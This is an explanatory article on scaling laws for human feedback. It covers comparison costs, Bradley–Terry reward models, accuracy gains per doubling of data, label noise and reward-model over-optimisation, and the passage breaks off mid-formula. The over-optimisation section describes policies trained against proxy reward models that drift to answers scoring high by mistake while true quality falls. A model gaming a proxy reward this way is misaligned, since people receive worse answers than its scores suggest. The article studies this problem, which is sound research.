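# Scaling laws for human feedback: predicting how many demonstrations and comparisons a performance target requires

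## What is a scaling law for human feedback, and what would it predict?

A scaling law for human feedback is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates the amount of feedback people give to the performance of the AI model trained on it. The feedback can be demonstrations or comparisons. A demonstration is an example of the desired behaviour that a person writes or performs. A comparison, or preference label, records one person's choice between two answers to the same prompt. Developers use both to turn a language model that only continues text into one that follows instructions, and roboticists use demonstrations to teach machines physical tasks. Collecting feedback from people is slow and expensive, so the formula would mainly be useful for budgeting. A team could collect a few small datasets and use them to work out how large the next one must be to reach a performance target.

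Suppose a team buys 10,000 human comparisons, trains a model on them, and finds that its score is too low. The team must decide whether to buy 2,000 more comparisons or 200,000. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the 2026 price of one human comparison at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 per human comparison, counting only labour, based on the crowdworker bill for a 2022 dataset. At $1.30 each, the first 10,000 comparisons cost $13,000, and the next purchase would cost either $2,600 or $260,000.

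Banerjee and colleagues tested a case very close to this one. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model with about seven billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts, using comparisons that people had made. Another AI model then judged the summaries. The win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the trained model's answer to a fixed baseline's, was 45% with 8,000 comparisons, 52% with 10,000 and 53% with 12,000. Each figure averages only two training runs, and it would be rash to guess from them what the win rate would be with 50,000 comparisons. A scaling law is supposed to let us calculate it.

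### How feedback gets into a model

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer takes a pretrained model, which has already learned from a very large body of text, and trains it directly on the demonstrations so that it learns to imitate them. Training reduces the loss −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the demonstrated answer y after the prompt x.

Comparisons usually pass through an intermediate model. In the standard procedure that Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out, a fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers and annotators choose between them. The developer trains a reward model on those choices, so that it gives each answer a score. The model whose behaviour is at stake, the policy, then learns to write answers that score well. It also pays a penalty for drifting from its starting point, so the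 quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the size of the penalty. A developer can also fix a limit on the divergence in advance, called a divergence budget. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Best-of-N sampling and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are shortcuts. Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. DPO trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Banerjee and colleagues used DPO after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers.

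Researchers collect comparisons because, as Lambert puts it, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. The preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the other. But a choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, whereas a written demonstration gives the model a target for every word.

### What a comparison says about a score

To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores:

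P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores and σ is the logistic function. The loss for one recorded comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the person made:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model scores two answers at 2.0 and 1.0. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer is σ(1), or 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the person prefers that answer and 1.31 if they pick the other one. A reward model with no information, which scores every answer the same, has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, on every comparison.

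Now suppose people really do split 73% to 27%. The average loss of this perfect reward model is 0.73 × 0.31 + 0.27 × 1.31, or about 0.58. More data cannot lower it, because the remaining loss comes from disagreement among people. For the same reason, accuracy, the share of comparisons on which the preferred answer got the higher score, cannot exceed 73%. Real annotators can disagree more than this. Banerjee and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 63% between annotators on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons of 2022. If two people drawn at random agree that often, even a reward model that always gave the majority's choice the higher score would match a single person's choice on only 63% to 75% of pairs, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs.

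### A power law with a floor

The usual candidate for a scaling law is a power law with a constant added:

L(n) = E + A n^(−b)

L(n) is the error or loss after training on n pieces of feedback. E is the floor, the error that remains however much data the team adds. A sets the size of the part that data can remove, and b, the exponent, sets how fast that part shrinks. Multiplying n by ten multiplies the removable part by 10^(−b), whatever n was to begin with. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows in its treatment of scaling laws, subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives a straight line,

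log(L − E) = log A − b log n

with slope −b. The same text treats the law as a local empirical model and not as a universal theorem, since different regimes can have different slopes. The line is also only as good as the estimate of E, which a few noisy runs pin down poorly.

For a budget the formula has to run backwards. To reach a target loss L*, solve for n:

n = (A / (L* − E))^(1/b)

With invented values of E = 0.50, A = 1 and b = 0.25, the team with 10,000 comparisons would have a reward-model loss of 0.60. To reach 0.55, it would need (1 / 0.05)⁴ = 160,000 comparisons in all, so 150,000 more, at a cost of $195,000. To get from there to 0.525, half as large a step, it would need 2.56 million in all, and the extra 2.4 million would cost $3.12 million. Halving the removable error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data, which is 4 times for an exponent of 0.5, 16 times for 0.25 and 1,024 times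 for 0.1.

At a target of exactly 0.50, the denominator is zero and the required n is infinite. At 0.49, the denominator is negative and the equation has no solution. A team that wants 0.49 has to change something other than n, such as the annotators' instructions or the size of the model.

### Where data scaling laws came from

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured learning curves at Baidu to estimate how much data and computation a given accuracy would require. They shuffled large training sets, took subsets that roughly doubled in size, starting at about 0.1% of the whole, and searched for the best-fitting model at each size. Error fell as a power law of training set size in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The measured exponents usually lay between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas earlier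 theory mostly predicted 0.5 or 1.

About two years later, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in model size, dataset size and computation, with some of these trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the exponents as about 0.095 for data and 0.076 for model size, so doubling either one lowers the loss by only a few per cent.

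The table lists exponents from both studies, but none of them involved human feedback in the sense used here. The last column is 2^(1/b), assuming a floor of zero.

| Task and measure | Source | Exponent b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, correct label not among top five guesses | Hestness and colleagues | 0.488 | 4 times |
| Images, top guess wrong | Hestness and colleagues | 0.309 | 9 times |
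| Speech, wrong characters | Hestness and colleagues | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation, wrong tokens | Hestness and colleagues | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Text, loss per token | Kaplan and colleagues | 0.095 | 1,500 times |
| Text, loss per word | Hestness and colleagues | 0.066 | 39,000 times |

Hestness and colleagues found that better architectures and optimisers lowered the whole curve without changing its slope; in the formula, they reduced A but not b. When b is small, reducing A saves a lot of data. Swapping one optimiser for another cut the loss of their character-level language models by about 5%. With an exponent of 0.095, getting the same improvement from more data alone would take about 1.7 times as much. This multiple is a data-efficiency gain, which is how many times more feedback one method needs than another to reach the same performance.

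Hestness and colleagues also found that the power law covers only the middle of the curve. With too few examples, a model does no better than guessing, and their image classifiers stayed at that level until they had roughly 25 images per class. With enough data, the curve should flatten at an irreducible error, and they name mislabelled examples as one likely cause. They did not reach that region in any real application, but they did see small models run out of capacity. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at around 860. So when a team adds feedback but keeps its model fixed, the error that remains may be partly due to the model's limited capacity rather than the labels.

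### What sits on the vertical axis

"Performance" can stand for at least five quantities in this field, and a law for one is not a law for another.

- **Reward-model loss** is the Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons kept out of training. It moves smoothly, which makes it the easiest to fit.
- **Reward-model accuracy** counts only which answer got the higher score. A correct ranking by a margin of 0.1 and one by a margin of 3 count the same, although their losses are 0.64 and 0.05.
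- **True reward** is the quality of the policy's answers as people would judge it. Asking people at every step costs too much, so many experiments use a gold reward model, a large reward model that stands in for people both to label the comparisons and to judge the result. True reward can fall while the trained reward model's score is still rising, which is over-optimisation.
- **Win rate** depends on the baseline and on the judge, and cannot pass 100%.
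- **Task success** is the share of attempts that achieve a stated goal, such as a robot putting a cup on a shelf.

The image classifiers in the table show how much the choice of metric matters. With the same models and training images, halving the top-one error takes more than twice as much data as halving the top-five error. The choice between true reward and win rate matters too, because the Bradley–Terry formula relates them nonlinearly. On a single prompt, raising the policy's score from equal to the baseline's to one point above it increases the expected win rate from 50% to 73%, while going from two points above to three increases it only from 88% to 95%. Even if true reward rose at a constant rate, the shrinking gains in win rate would make additional feedback look less and less useful.

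### Why the laws for pretraining text do not carry over

One obstacle to applying an exponent from Kaplan and colleagues to comparisons is the narrow range of collection sizes. Among the sets that Banerjee and colleagues list, those in which recruited annotators compared answers run from 18,000 to 93,000 examples, which is less than one order of magnitude. Smaller collections would add data points, but performance may barely change at those sizes. On summarisation, two of Banerjee and colleagues' three models stayed close to a win rate of zero with up to 769 human comparisons, then rose sharply at 10,000, so a $1,000 pilot would have shown almost no improvement in those two models.

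In a commercial project, the 50,000th comparison may not resemble the first 10,000 at all. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, under which a vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the late ones. Teams also prefer comparisons between answers from recent versions of their own model, so the prompts and answers can change as the collection grows. Hestness and colleagues, by contrast, shuffled their data so that a small sample would resemble the whole.

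Annotators also make errors. If these were random, more labels would average them out, and Lambert describes human preference data as high in noise but low in bias, at least compared with labels from AI models. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute that the bias is low. In two RLHF datasets, they found that annotators' inconsistency leaned in particular directions, and that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Their evidence concerns judgements about values, where people may hold no settled opinion, and it may not extend to judgements about whether a summary is accurate. Where it does apply, measured error could fall smoothly as labels are added while the model learns the wrong answers, and a test set labelled by the same people would not reveal the problem.

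The hardest difference to handle is that feedback goes into a model that already has skills. In the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B had a win rate of 41% before any training on summaries. The rate fell to 20% with 230 human comparisons and was still only 31% with 3,000. It took about 6,000 comparisons, or $7,800 worth, to return to 41%. They suggest that a small fine-tuning set damages an existing ability before there is enough data to improve it; the two models that could hardly summarise at the outset had no comparable ability to lose. The formula L(n) = E + A n^(−b) only allows error to fall as n grows, so a fit to Qwen's results would have to leave out the smallest collections, which are also the cheapest to make.

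## How does a reward model improve as people compare more answers?

In three projects between 2020 and 2022, reward models gained roughly one to two percentage points of accuracy each time the number of human comparisons doubled. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI measured the earliest of these gains, on summaries of Reddit posts, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons made by hired labellers. Doubling the comparisons raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 points, so the eightfold increase from 8,000 to 64,000 raised it by a little over three points. Doubling the size of the model raised accuracy by about 1.8 points.

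The largest gains may already have been made, since the model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on all the data, was approaching the accuracy of a single human. On news articles, which it had not seen in training, it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, while labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. However, it had a bias towards length that an overall accuracy figure would not reveal. When labellers edited a summary to improve it, the model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, almost as often as other people did (84.1%). When the improvement also made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

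A year later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer long questions by searching the web and quoting sources. Contractors compared pairs of answers, checking whether the quoted sources supported each claim, and took about ten minutes per pair. Of roughly 21,500 comparisons, 16,000 went into training and the rest into evaluation. Across reward models of 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, doubling the comparisons added about 1.8 points of accuracy. Doubling the parameters added only about 0.4 points, though this trend was noisier. If the gain from doubling the comparisons stayed the same, the next 1.8 points would have taken another 16,000 comparisons, or about 2,700 hours of work.

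At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, moved to open-ended dialogue. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful of two replies. In a separate "red-teaming" set they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the worse one. The main dataset held about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming ones, and the seven reward models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the data. For helpfulness alone, where the trend was steadier, they fitted

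accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. They do not state the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, doubling the comparisons adds 1.0 point and doubling the parameters adds 0.5.

Bai and colleagues took this curve from single training runs, recording accuracy during one pass through the data. The value at 20,000 comparisons therefore describes an unfinished run, whereas a team with only 20,000 comparisons would tune and finish its training on them. Bai and colleagues had also already trained their reward models on comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, which are not included in D.

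Meta then collected far more comparisons. *Llama 2* (2023) describes 1.4 million that people made under Meta's guidelines. Open datasets brought the total to 2.9 million, including about a million comparisons from StackExchange and 33,000 from a synthetic set. As new batches arrived each week, Meta trained reward models of several sizes on all the data collected so far. Larger models were more accurate with the same amount of data, and accuracy had not levelled off by the end. Meta concluded that more annotation would bring further improvement, but did not state the gain per doubling of the data.

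That curve is hard to read as a data scaling law because Meta kept taking new answers from the latest version of its chat model. Bai and colleagues found that reward-model accuracy drops when both answers in a pair score highly, partly because good answers tend to be close in quality. An improving chat model therefore tends to produce harder comparisons, so a reward model could improve while its accuracy on the newest batch stayed the same.

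| Source | Task | Human comparisons | Reward-model parameters | Accuracy gain per doubling of comparisons | Accuracy gain per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 8,000 to 64,000 | 160 million to 13 billion | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Nakano and colleagues | Answers with web sources | up to 16,000 | 760 million to 175 billion | 1.8 points | 0.4 points |
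| Bai and colleagues | Helpfulness in dialogue | up to about 96,000 | 13 million to 52 billion | 1.0 point (natural log) | 0.5 points (natural log) |
| *Llama 2* | Helpfulness and safety in dialogue | up to 1.4 million, plus open sets | several sizes | still rising, no slope stated | larger is better, no slope stated |

Bai and colleagues ask whether a developer should spend on a larger dataset or a larger model. Judging by the three slopes, doubling the model's size helped about as much as multiplying the number of comparisons by 3.1 in the summary experiment, 1.4 in the dialogue experiment and 1.2 in WebGPT. (The dialogue ratio is the same whatever the base of the logarithm.) The experiments covered different ranges of model size, so these ratios may differ partly because larger models gain less from further growth. The tasks also differed, and nobody varied the task or the size range while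 holding the other fixed.

### What a fixed gain per doubling means

A fixed gain per doubling is a straight line when the number of comparisons is plotted on a logarithmic scale:

accuracy(n) = a + g log₂(n / n₀)

Here, a is the accuracy at n₀ comparisons and g is the gain per doubling. Each gain of g costs twice as much as the one before. At $1.30 a comparison, the first 1.1 points beyond 64,000 comparisons would cost $83,000, and the next 1.1 would cost $166,000.

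For accuracy, the power law with a floor turns into one with a ceiling, C:

accuracy(n) = C − A n^(−b)

Under a power law with exponent b, each doubling of the number of comparisons adds 2^(−b) times as much accuracy as the previous one, so the total gain still to come is finite. On the data collected so far, a power law is nearly impossible to tell apart from a straight line, where every doubling adds the same amount. In the summary experiment, three doublings brought 3.3 points. The straight line splits them into 1.1, 1.1 and 1.1, while a power law with an exponent of 0.25 splits them into 1.3, 1.1 and 0.9. The two curves never differ by more than about 0.2 points, which is less than the standard error of about 0.6 points on a single accuracy figure from a test set of 5,500 comparisons, the size Nakano and colleagues used.

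The line and the power law diverge beyond the range of the data. For an increase from 64,000 to 512,000 comparisons, the line predicts a gain of 3.3 points and the power law predicts 2.0. For an increase from 64,000 to 65 million, the line predicts 11 points and the power law predicts 4.0, with less than one more point possible from any amount of additional data. Either formula is adequate for planning one more doubling, but a team planning a hundredfold increase needs to know which is right, and a slope alone can't determine that.

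The formula that Bai and colleagues fitted could use natural or base-10 logarithms, and the difference greatly changes the estimated cost. To go from 72% to 75% with a model of 100 billion parameters, a team would need about 590,000 comparisons in all with natural logarithms, or 8 million with base-10. If the team already had 80,000, the rest would cost $660,000 with natural logarithms or $10.3 million with base-10. The natural logarithm is the more likely reading, since it gives a slope close to the one from the summary experiment.

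Accuracy cannot keep following the straight line, because it cannot exceed 100%. With natural logarithms, the dialogue formula reaches 100% at about 10 trillion comparisons, far more than anyone will collect. Disagreement among people limits accuracy much earlier. For example, the 66.9% agreement on the news summaries would put the ceiling somewhere between 67% and 79%.

Agreement rates can mislead when used as ceilings on a reward model's accuracy. The 63% that Banerjee and colleagues cite for Anthropic's data is the rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers on about 320 comparisons, not the rate at which crowdworkers agreed with each other. Reward models can exceed 63% on this dataset because they learn to predict the crowdworkers' choices, including preferences that the researchers do not share.

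Meta's annotators recorded how much better the chosen answer was, and reward model accuracy fell as the answers got closer in quality. On Meta's helpfulness test, the helpfulness reward model picked the preferred answer in 80.7% of pairs marked "significantly better", 67.5% of those marked "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for "negligibly better" or unsure. The overall average was 63.2%. Accuracy in the last group is barely above chance, and more labels may not help much there because annotators also agree less on similar answers.

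Average accuracy therefore depends on how many near-ties the test set contains. Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison on which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference, which makes a test easier without improving any model. Near-ties may also matter less for training a policy, so *Llama 2* stresses accuracy on clearly different answers. A developer could reasonably track accuracy on clearly different answers separately and stop buying data when it levels off.

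### What theory predicts

Statistical theory has a definite prediction for an idealised reward model. Suppose that each answer y to a prompt x has d measurable features, such as its length or its number of false claims, and that its true score is a weighted sum of them:

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

φ lists the features and θ lists the weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers the first of two answers is σ(θ · z), where z is the difference between their features. Estimating θ is then ordinary logistic regression. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the set of weights that makes the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the Bradley–Terry loss. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that this estimate converges when the true reward is linear in this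 way.

The standard large-sample theory of maximum likelihood gives the speed. With n independent comparisons, and with n much larger than d, the expected loss on new comparisons of the same kind is about

L(n) ≈ E + d / (2n)

This is again the power law with a floor, where A = d/2 and the exponent is 1. With 100 features, 5,000 comparisons would bring the loss within 0.01 of its floor on average. The typical error in a score difference shrinks more slowly, in proportion to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. Theorists usually want a stronger guarantee than an average. Chen and colleagues define sample complexity as the smallest number of samples that keeps the error below a chosen threshold with high probability.

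The guarantee applies to comparisons like those in the training set. Coverage is how well the training data represent the answers that the reward model will later have to score. Suppose only one comparison in a hundred involves answers of different lengths. Only those comparisons carry information about the weight on length, so estimating it as precisely as the other weights takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. If the two answers in every pair have the same length, the data contain no information about that weight, however large n is. For example, Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose reference summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A reward model could not learn from such data how people feel about a 300-word summary.

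Poor coverage matters most once a policy is trained on the scores, because training favors high-scoring answers and can lead the policy to ones whose scores are high by mistake. Zhu and colleagues proved that a policy trained on the maximum-likelihood reward can fail even though the reward estimate converges. A pessimistic version of the estimate, which lowers scores where the data leave them uncertain, produces a better policy under certain coverage assumptions. Chen and colleagues describe the same difficulty for all learning from a fixed dataset, where the data may cover too little or may not match what the learned policy does.

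The size of a dataset also depends on what counts as one comparison. Some teams ask people to rank several answers, and a ranking of four answers can be split into six pairs, but those pairs are not independent choices. Zhu and colleagues showed that an estimate from the split pairs still converges, but that fitting the whole ranking at once makes better use of the data when the sample is large. In Anthropic's dialogues, a typical conversation supplied about four comparisons, all from the same person on the same subject, so 96,000 of these comparisons probably carry less information than 96,000 from separate conversations would.

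The bound is of little use for a large neural network. If d were the number of parameters, a network with 6.7 billion of them and 64,000 comparisons would have an excess loss of about 52,000. Yet scoring all answers the same gives a loss of only 0.69 per comparison, and Stiennon and colleagues' model of that size worked well. Pretraining gives the network most of what it needs, so the comparisons adjust far fewer things than it has parameters. If a developer instead froze the network and trained only a final layer on 4,000 of its internal features, d would be 4,000 and the predicted excess loss would be a believable 0.03. But the true reward need not be a weighted sum of those features, and developers usually train the whole network, which changes the features as it learns.

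The theory also predicts the wrong shape for the curve. With an exponent of 1, each doubling of the data would reduce the loss by half as much as the previous doubling, and the curve would soon flatten. Bai and colleagues found a roughly log-linear trend, in which the gain per doubling shrinks much more slowly, if at all. This may be because a network learns the common distinctions between good and bad answers early and keeps encountering rarer ones as the data grow, whereas the theory assumes a fixed set of features. Chen and colleagues work mainly with problems that have finitely many situations and actions, which they present as a first step towards richer settings. For now, the theory is more useful for identifying which comparisons are missing than for estimating how many a team should buy.

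### Why the slope depends on the dataset

Meta's helpfulness reward model scored 63.2% on Meta's own helpfulness test and 72.0% on Anthropic's. The second score is almost exactly what Bai and colleagues' formula gives for 80,000 of Anthropic's comparisons, although Meta's model was trained on far more comparisons than that. The results are only loosely comparable because the base models and test splits differ, but they suggest that each comparison of Meta's chats improved accuracy on Anthropic's test less than another of Anthropic's comparisons would have.

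Bai and colleagues saw something similar when they trained their own reward models on OpenAI's summary comparisons. The learning curves looked quite different from those for dialogue, and they changed sharply between models of a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. Bai and colleagues could not describe the curves with a simple formula. They suggest that the change may be related to the size of the model that wrote the summaries, about 6 billion parameters. If they are right, the slope of 1.1 points that OpenAI reported for those data is an average over reward models that learn at different rates.

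Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested the dependence on the dataset directly. They trained the same base models, with 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on four public datasets:

- HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons from Anthropic
- LMSYS, votes by people who compared chatbots' answers on a public website
- SafeRLHF, a set of about 30,000 examples concerned with safety
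- UltraFeedback, in which a model supplied the labels

One study examined the scale, label noise and information content of preference datasets. It evaluated each reward model on held-out comparisons from the model's own dataset and on RewardBench, a standard benchmark that covers chat, reasoning and safety.

When tested on held-out data from the dataset they were trained on, reward models gained most from SafeRLHF, at 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling of the data, depending on the base model. LMSYS is about as small as SafeRLHF and gave less, so dataset size probably doesn't explain the whole difference, although small datasets can look steep because their doublings come early in the curve. Shen and colleagues also measured how much of each dataset a model needs to reach 95% of the accuracy it gets from the whole. It needed at least half of SafeRLHF but between 10% and 25% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF,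 so most of the HH-RLHF comparisons added little on this measure.

Dataset size mattered even less on RewardBench, where more data often failed to improve the score and sometimes lowered it. Ten thousand examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF, but the best dataset depended on the task. SafeRLHF led on safety at every sample size, HH-RLHF led on reasoning, and UltraFeedback, which has synthetic labels, led on chat. A team that wants a reward model for safety would waste its money on a set of general conversations ten times larger, and a team that wants one for reasoning might waste its money on safety data. Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a preference dataset report how much better a reward model performs when trained on the whole set than on a tenth or a quarter of it.

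To study label noise, researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the training pairs. They reported that performance held up until 30 to 40% of the labels were wrong. With 30% of labels flipped, most models kept more than 90% of their original accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter base model, however, kept only 78.9% of its original accuracy on HH-RLHF. If its accuracy had started at 70%, it would have fallen to about 55%, losing about three quarters of its advantage over random guessing.

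A short calculation shows why ranking can survive so much noise and what the noise costs. If people prefer answer 1 with probability q and a share p of labels is flipped, the recorded preference becomes

p + (1 − 2p) q

If a fraction p of labels is flipped at random and p is below one half, the better answer still wins more often, so with enough data the ranking comes out right. But its margin over 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2p, which is 0.4 when 30% of labels are flipped. Detecting a slight preference with the same confidence then takes about 1 / 0.4², or six times, as many comparisons. Random flips therefore have mostly the same effect as having fewer comparisons. Flips that lean in one direction, like the annotator inconsistencies that Ghafouri and colleagues found, do not average out.

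Shen and colleagues found that their models' predictions shrank towards 50% as noise increased. This shrinkage hardly affects accuracy, but it would affect reward-model loss and the size of the reward differences that a policy trains on.

They measured information content by how similar the two answers in a pair were, comparing their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). HH-RLHF contained many more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback. They then trained models on dissimilar pairs only and compared them with models trained on random samples of the same size. The dissimilar pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference at a billion parameters and above. So for models of realistic size, similarity between answers does not explain much of the gap between datasets, and a filter that helps in a small experiment may do nothing at full scale.

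### Whether the early slopes still hold

Current base models may gain less from additional comparisons. In all four datasets that Shen and colleagues studied, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling of the data than the smaller ones did. A capable model can also predict many of people's preferences before it is trained on any comparisons. Meta tested GPT-4 on pairs of responses from its helpfulness test, without training it on the task. GPT-4 chose the same response as the annotators 58.6% of the time, while Meta's own reward model reached 63.2% after training on all of Meta's comparison data.

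More recent collections are much larger, but they mix sources of labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and a collection of 40 million preference pairs, of which 26 million remained after curation. People checked part of the data under a strict protocol, and language models guided by those human judgements checked the rest. The pipeline also searched for pairs that the current reward model got wrong. The curated set is almost nine doublings larger than OpenAI's 64,000, but the added pairs are not all new human choices or drawn at random, so growth in this dataset cannot confirm or refute a slope measured on human labels. *WorldPM* (2025) found scaling trends on test sets with well-defined answers but no clear trend on subjective ones, which suggests that a single slope is unlikely to fit all kinds of judgement.

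The 2026 experiments by Banerjee and colleagues use human comparisons and recent models, but they track the policy's win rate, not the reward model's accuracy. It is therefore unclear whether doubling the number of human comparisons still adds one or two points of accuracy, and a team would benefit from measuring the gain per doubling on its own data. With 10,000 comparisons, it could train reward models on 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 of them. At 1.1 points per doubling, accuracy would rise by 2.2 points over that range. Accuracy measured on a test set of 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Scoring every model on the same test pairs reduces the error in the difference between models, but the team would probably still need to set aside several thousand comparisons for testing to see the gain clearly.

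## How much of that improvement reaches the trained model?

A more accurate reward model is useful only if the policy trained on it gives better answers. Over-optimisation limits the improvement in answers because their true quality rises with the reward-model score at first, then falls while the score keeps rising. More comparisons should raise the peak in quality and delay the fall, but the size of that effect has been hard to estimate.

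### Replacing people with a gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to measure over-optimisation across many reward models and strengths of optimisation. The differences were often small, so each measurement would have needed many human labels. They used a gold reward model in place of human labellers. It had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3.

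The gold model always chose the answer it scored higher in each pair. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, which they call proxies, on up to 90,000 of these choices. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With the distance measured as d = √KL, two formulas fitted the results:

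best-of-N: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, α sets how fast it rises at first, and β sets how soon the proxy's errors start to reduce it. For best-of-N, KL = log N − (N − 1)/N. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is 1.0 and comes from choosing the best of about 150 answers. If better data lowered β to 0.20, the peak would rise to 1.25 and come from choosing the best of about 1,400.

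Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested it on up to 60,000. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so a divergence limit that suits one method doesn't suit the other.

Some loss is unavoidable with an imperfect proxy. Suppose its score equals true quality plus a random error. Picking the highest-scoring answer then partly selects for large positive errors. If quality and error are independent and Gaussian with the same variance, true quality rises on average by only half as much as the score. This kind of error therefore shrinks the gain but cannot make true quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to poor coverage, since optimisation leads the policy to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

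The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" illustrates the problem. Out of 10 answers, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes that let water through, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. A person would surely have preferred the sponge, so the gold model also makes mistakes.

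### What the gold model showed about data size

To study data size, Gao and colleagues mostly held the proxy at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons. More comparisons brought higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, and gold scores after optimisation were correspondingly poor. Repeating the same data barely helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, just below the 0.693 expected from guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

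They found that α and β changed smoothly as the proxy grew, which let them predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size. They found no good formula for the effect of data size, where the trends were, in their words, "not as cleanly described". There was only weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whatever mix of model size and data produced that loss. If this holds, a team could estimate the policy's peak gold score from reward-model loss, which is easy to measure.

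The threshold of 2,000 comparisons may not apply to human labels. The gold model's labels were consistent, whereas annotators disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves. The proxies and the gold model were also all versions of GPT-3. If they share some errors, a proxy will look more reliable when measured against the gold model than it would against people. The method also measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. Gao and colleagues say its main limitation is that it leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want.

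### A formula for comparisons and divergence together

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose the missing formula. They derive it from a simplified problem with a very large set of possible answers. Each answer has a true reward, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers relevant. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, so its answers are worth μ on average. The trained policy can use M comparisons and may move away from the starting policy by a KL divergence of at most K. However it uses the comparisons, its average gain over the starting policy satisfies

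gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

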